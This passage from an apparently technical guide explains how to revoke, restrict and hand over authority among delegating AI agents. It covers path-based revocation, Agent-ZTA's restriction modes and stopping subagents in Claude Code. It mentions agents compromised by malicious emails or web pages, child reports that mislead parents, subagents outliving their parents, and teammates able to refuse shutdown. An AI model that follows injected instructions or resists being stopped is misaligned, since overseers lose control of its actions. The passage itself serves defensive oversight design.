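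A cascade can also miss a right that a subagent didn't get from its parent. For example, the buyer gets its payment right directly from the manufacturer's grant service, so withdrawing the purchasing agent's grant leaves the buyer able to pay but without a parent to direct it. The grant service should tie such a right to the task as well as to the buyer, so that the right ends when Dana stops the task.

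### A child with two parents

A child should sometimes keep its access when one parent withdraws it. Suppose the purchasing agent and a repair-planning agent share a parts checker, which has started a translator. If the purchasing agent no longer needs the checker, the repair-planning agent may still need the checker and the translator.

Liu and colleagues propose that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted starting point, here the manufacturer. Let G be the network of delegations, reach(G) the set of agents connected to that starting point, and e the delegation that somebody withdraws. The agents that should lose authority are

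reach(G) − reach(G − e),

meaning those with a path before the withdrawal and none after it. In the example, removing the purchasing agent's delegation to the checker leaves the path through the repair agent, so nobody loses authority. The software has to apply this test separately to each permission. If only the purchasing agent gave the checker access to Supplier A's drawings, the checker should lose the drawings and keep the rest.

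Two simpler rules fail in such cases. A rule that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the checker and the translator in the middle of the repair agent's work. A rule that works only inside one company would fail to stop the translator if it belonged to another firm and the checker had lost its last parent.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 500 runs of sample workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, and simulated 1,960 withdrawals. The rule that cancels everything below was exactly right in 35.7% of cases. It also cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent still authorised it. The one-company rule was right in 49% of cases and missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a company boundary.

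VERA was right every time, but its own definition was also the standard for judging the answers, so this mainly confirms that the program computes that definition correctly. The simpler rules' failures are more informative, although the researchers chose the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often these rules would fail in business. Steps with several parents do seem to be common. At least one appeared in 31 of 47 workflow graphs taken from 28 independent LangGraph applications, though these graphs don't record who granted which rights.

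Software can also mishandle several withdrawals made at once. Suppose the manufacturer discovers an attack and withdraws both delegations to the checker. If the software tests each withdrawal against the original network, it finds a surviving path both times and leaves the checker running. It has to remove both delegations before it looks for paths. In random networks, testing the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled cases. People are most likely to make several withdrawals together in an emergency, so this mistake is worse than its frequency suggests.

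The rule assumes that either parent's permission is enough. If the manufacturer requires both parents to agree, losing one parent's permission should end the checker's access, and VERA would need a different test. The rule also gives the right answer only for withdrawals that have reached whoever is verifying access, and it relies on other software to deliver that news.

### Restricting a child whose credential is still valid

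Sometimes nobody is ready to withdraw a grant. Suppose a monitor reports that the purchasing agent has read a malicious email and may be following it. The buyer's credential is valid and the buyer hasn't changed, but its instructions come from the purchasing agent, which may be working for an attacker.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate what a child has received from what it may use at the moment. In simplified form, its current rights are

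E = D ∩ C ∩ K.

D is the set of rights the child received through its delegation chain. C is what the current security mode of its branch of the tree allows. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode, and jail mode allows at most a few harmless operations. K is what the company's policy allows, given the reported condition of the child and of the agents above it.

A checkpoint outside the model first verifies the path of delegations behind each request and checks that the operation is in D. It then looks up the condition of every agent on that path that is relevant to the operation under the policy. If a required report is missing or too old, the checkpoint refuses the request. Otherwise, it applies the two remaining restrictions.

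The manufacturer's policy could make permission to change an order, but not to read one, depend on the purchasing agent's condition. After the monitor's report, the buyer could then still read order 812 but not update it. If the purchasing agent recovered, the buyer could regain its old rights without a new credential, but never more than D. Problems with an agent outside the buyer's path wouldn't affect the buyer's rights.

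Restrictions can also pass from a subagent to its parent. If the price researcher reads a malicious web page, the system can put that branch in jail mode and re-examine anything the purchasing agent does based on the researcher's report, while the purchasing agent's other tasks continue. If a monitor noticed the problem in time, this could interrupt the attacks that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated, in which a child's report misled its parent.

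Khan and Syed present six worked decisions and argue for five properties, but they ran no experiment. Some of the properties follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, a restriction can never add a right, because E is an intersection that includes D. Khan and Syed also accept that only a direct comparison could show whether their design improves on an existing policy system that has the same information about the chain.

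The design doesn't detect compromised agents or cancel an operation that has already started. Its rule for missing reports is safe but could be disruptive, since a monitor that went offline would block every order that depended on its reports. Somebody also has to decide which agents matter for which operations. Agent-ZTA looks most useful between a first suspicion and a decision, because a restriction is easier to undo than a revocation and gives Dana time to investigate.

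### What stopping means in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent that starts background children in an interactive terminal session waits for their results before it finishes. It also waits in unattended runs and in programs built on the Agent SDK, unless the developer has turned off the setting that lets Claude start forks. In that case, a child can outlast the subagent that started it, and it then reports to the main conversation. Linux similarly gives orphaned processes a new parent.

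A shell command can also keep running after the turn in which a background subagent started it. Messaging the subagent doesn't stop the command. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), since 3 November 2026 a message from another agent moves the running command into the background so that the subagent can read the message sooner. If the purchasing agent writes "don't send that order" while a script is sending it, the script keeps running.

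Whole sessions can run in the background too. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that a separate supervisor process runs them, so they continue after the user closes the terminal.

| Action | Effect |
| :- | :- |
| The user presses Esc in the main conversation | Interrupts the current response or tool call |
| The user stops one subagent | Ends its run, and Claude can't restart it with a message |
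| Claude stops one subagent | Ends its run, but a later message from Claude restarts it |
| The user presses the shortcut for stopping all background subagents twice | Ends every background subagent in the session |
| The user closes the terminal | Leaves background sessions running |
| The user runs `claude stop` or shuts down the computer | Stops the background session |

Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes the shortcut, which may differ between versions. The shortcut is the safest choice for a user who isn't sure which child agents are running.

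Together, the second and third rows rightly give the user's decision more weight than the model's. The user can undo that decision by typing into the stopped subagent's transcript, which stays in the panel for 30 seconds. Once the user has done so, Claude's messages can restart the subagent again.

Claude can also resume a finished subagent with its full conversation history, except for the built-in Explore and Plan subagents, which return no ID for Claude to use. Since 6 November, users have also been able to reopen finished subagents from a task list, even after restarting the program. Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts for 30 days by default. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that a negotiator no longer has access to Supplier A's prices once its job is over.

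Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, in which a lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down and the teammate can agree or refuse with an explanation. Refusal is useful if the teammate is halfway through a payment, but dangerous if it has read a malicious message. The user can also stop a teammate directly. This is necessary if subagents are to obey stop requests, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, requires of its models.

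### Stopping the buyer before it pays

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revoking a credential depends on how far an operation has got. For the order of 500 parts, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Effect of revoking the buyer's credential | What remains to be done |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The buyer hasn't sent the order | Prevents it | Release the reserved money or appoint another buyer |
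| The buyer sent it but got no reply | Blocks a second attempt | Ask Supplier A whether it received the order |
| A has accepted, but the buyer hasn't paid | Prevents the buyer from paying | Pay A on delivery or agree a cancellation |
| The buyer has paid | None | Record the payment |

In the third stage, revocation makes things worse unless somebody takes over from the agent. The manufacturer still owes $4,000 to A on delivery, and the agent that was going to pay it is gone.

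A hand-back record tells the next agent what is unfinished. For the buyer, it could contain:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Duty | Pay Supplier A $4,000 for 500 parts |
| Identifier | Order 812 |
| State | A has accepted; delivery on Friday; no payment attempted |
| Money | $4,000 reserved in the ledger |
| Evidence | A's confirmation and the manager's signed approval |
| Restrictions | Don't disclose any supplier's prices |
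| Successor | The purchasing agent, or Dana if it has stopped |

The buyer can't write this record after it has been stopped, and a crash gives no warning. The harness should therefore update the record throughout the job and note each outside action before carrying it out. If the buyer crashes while sending a payment, the record will show an attempt with an unknown result. If the harness instead waited for A's reply before recording the payment, the successor would see no attempt and might pay again.

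A successor may also create duplicates by changing the plan. According to Zhou and Zhang, ordinary methods for repeating a failed request assume that the second attempt matches the first. After a timeout, an agent may split the order in two or use a different tool, and then the original identifier can no longer be used to detect the repeat. The successor should find out what happened to order 812 before it plans anything new.

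If the manufacturer no longer wants the parts, it can try a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. It could cancel the order or return the parts for a refund, but both need A's cooperation. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, its own organisation can't reverse it alone, and any dispute moves at human or legal speed. Some acts have no compensating action. If the negotiator has told Supplier B what A charges, it can send a second email asking B to ignore the price, but B still knows it.

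A compensating action also requires authority, which a full revocation removes. The buyer can't cancel an order through A's website after the manufacturer has withdrawn the buyer's access. If Dana stops the buyer only because her plans have changed, she could leave it a short-lived right to cancel order 812 and nothing else. If she no longer trusts it, she should cut off all its access and give that right to a successor.

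It is best to name the successor before the child starts. The parent is the natural choice, but it may have disappeared by the time it is needed, so the list of successors should end with a person or a service that is always running. The successor needs the record, control of the reserved $4,000 and its own credential, because using the buyer's would require keeping the access that Dana has just ended. Until the successor accepts the duty, it should stay on a list that somebody monitors.

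If somebody stops a buyer because it read a malicious message, its successor should be a fresh agent rather than a fork or a resumed copy. A fork or resumed copy would bring back the whole conversation, including the message. A fresh agent can pay Supplier A from the harness's record without reading the message.
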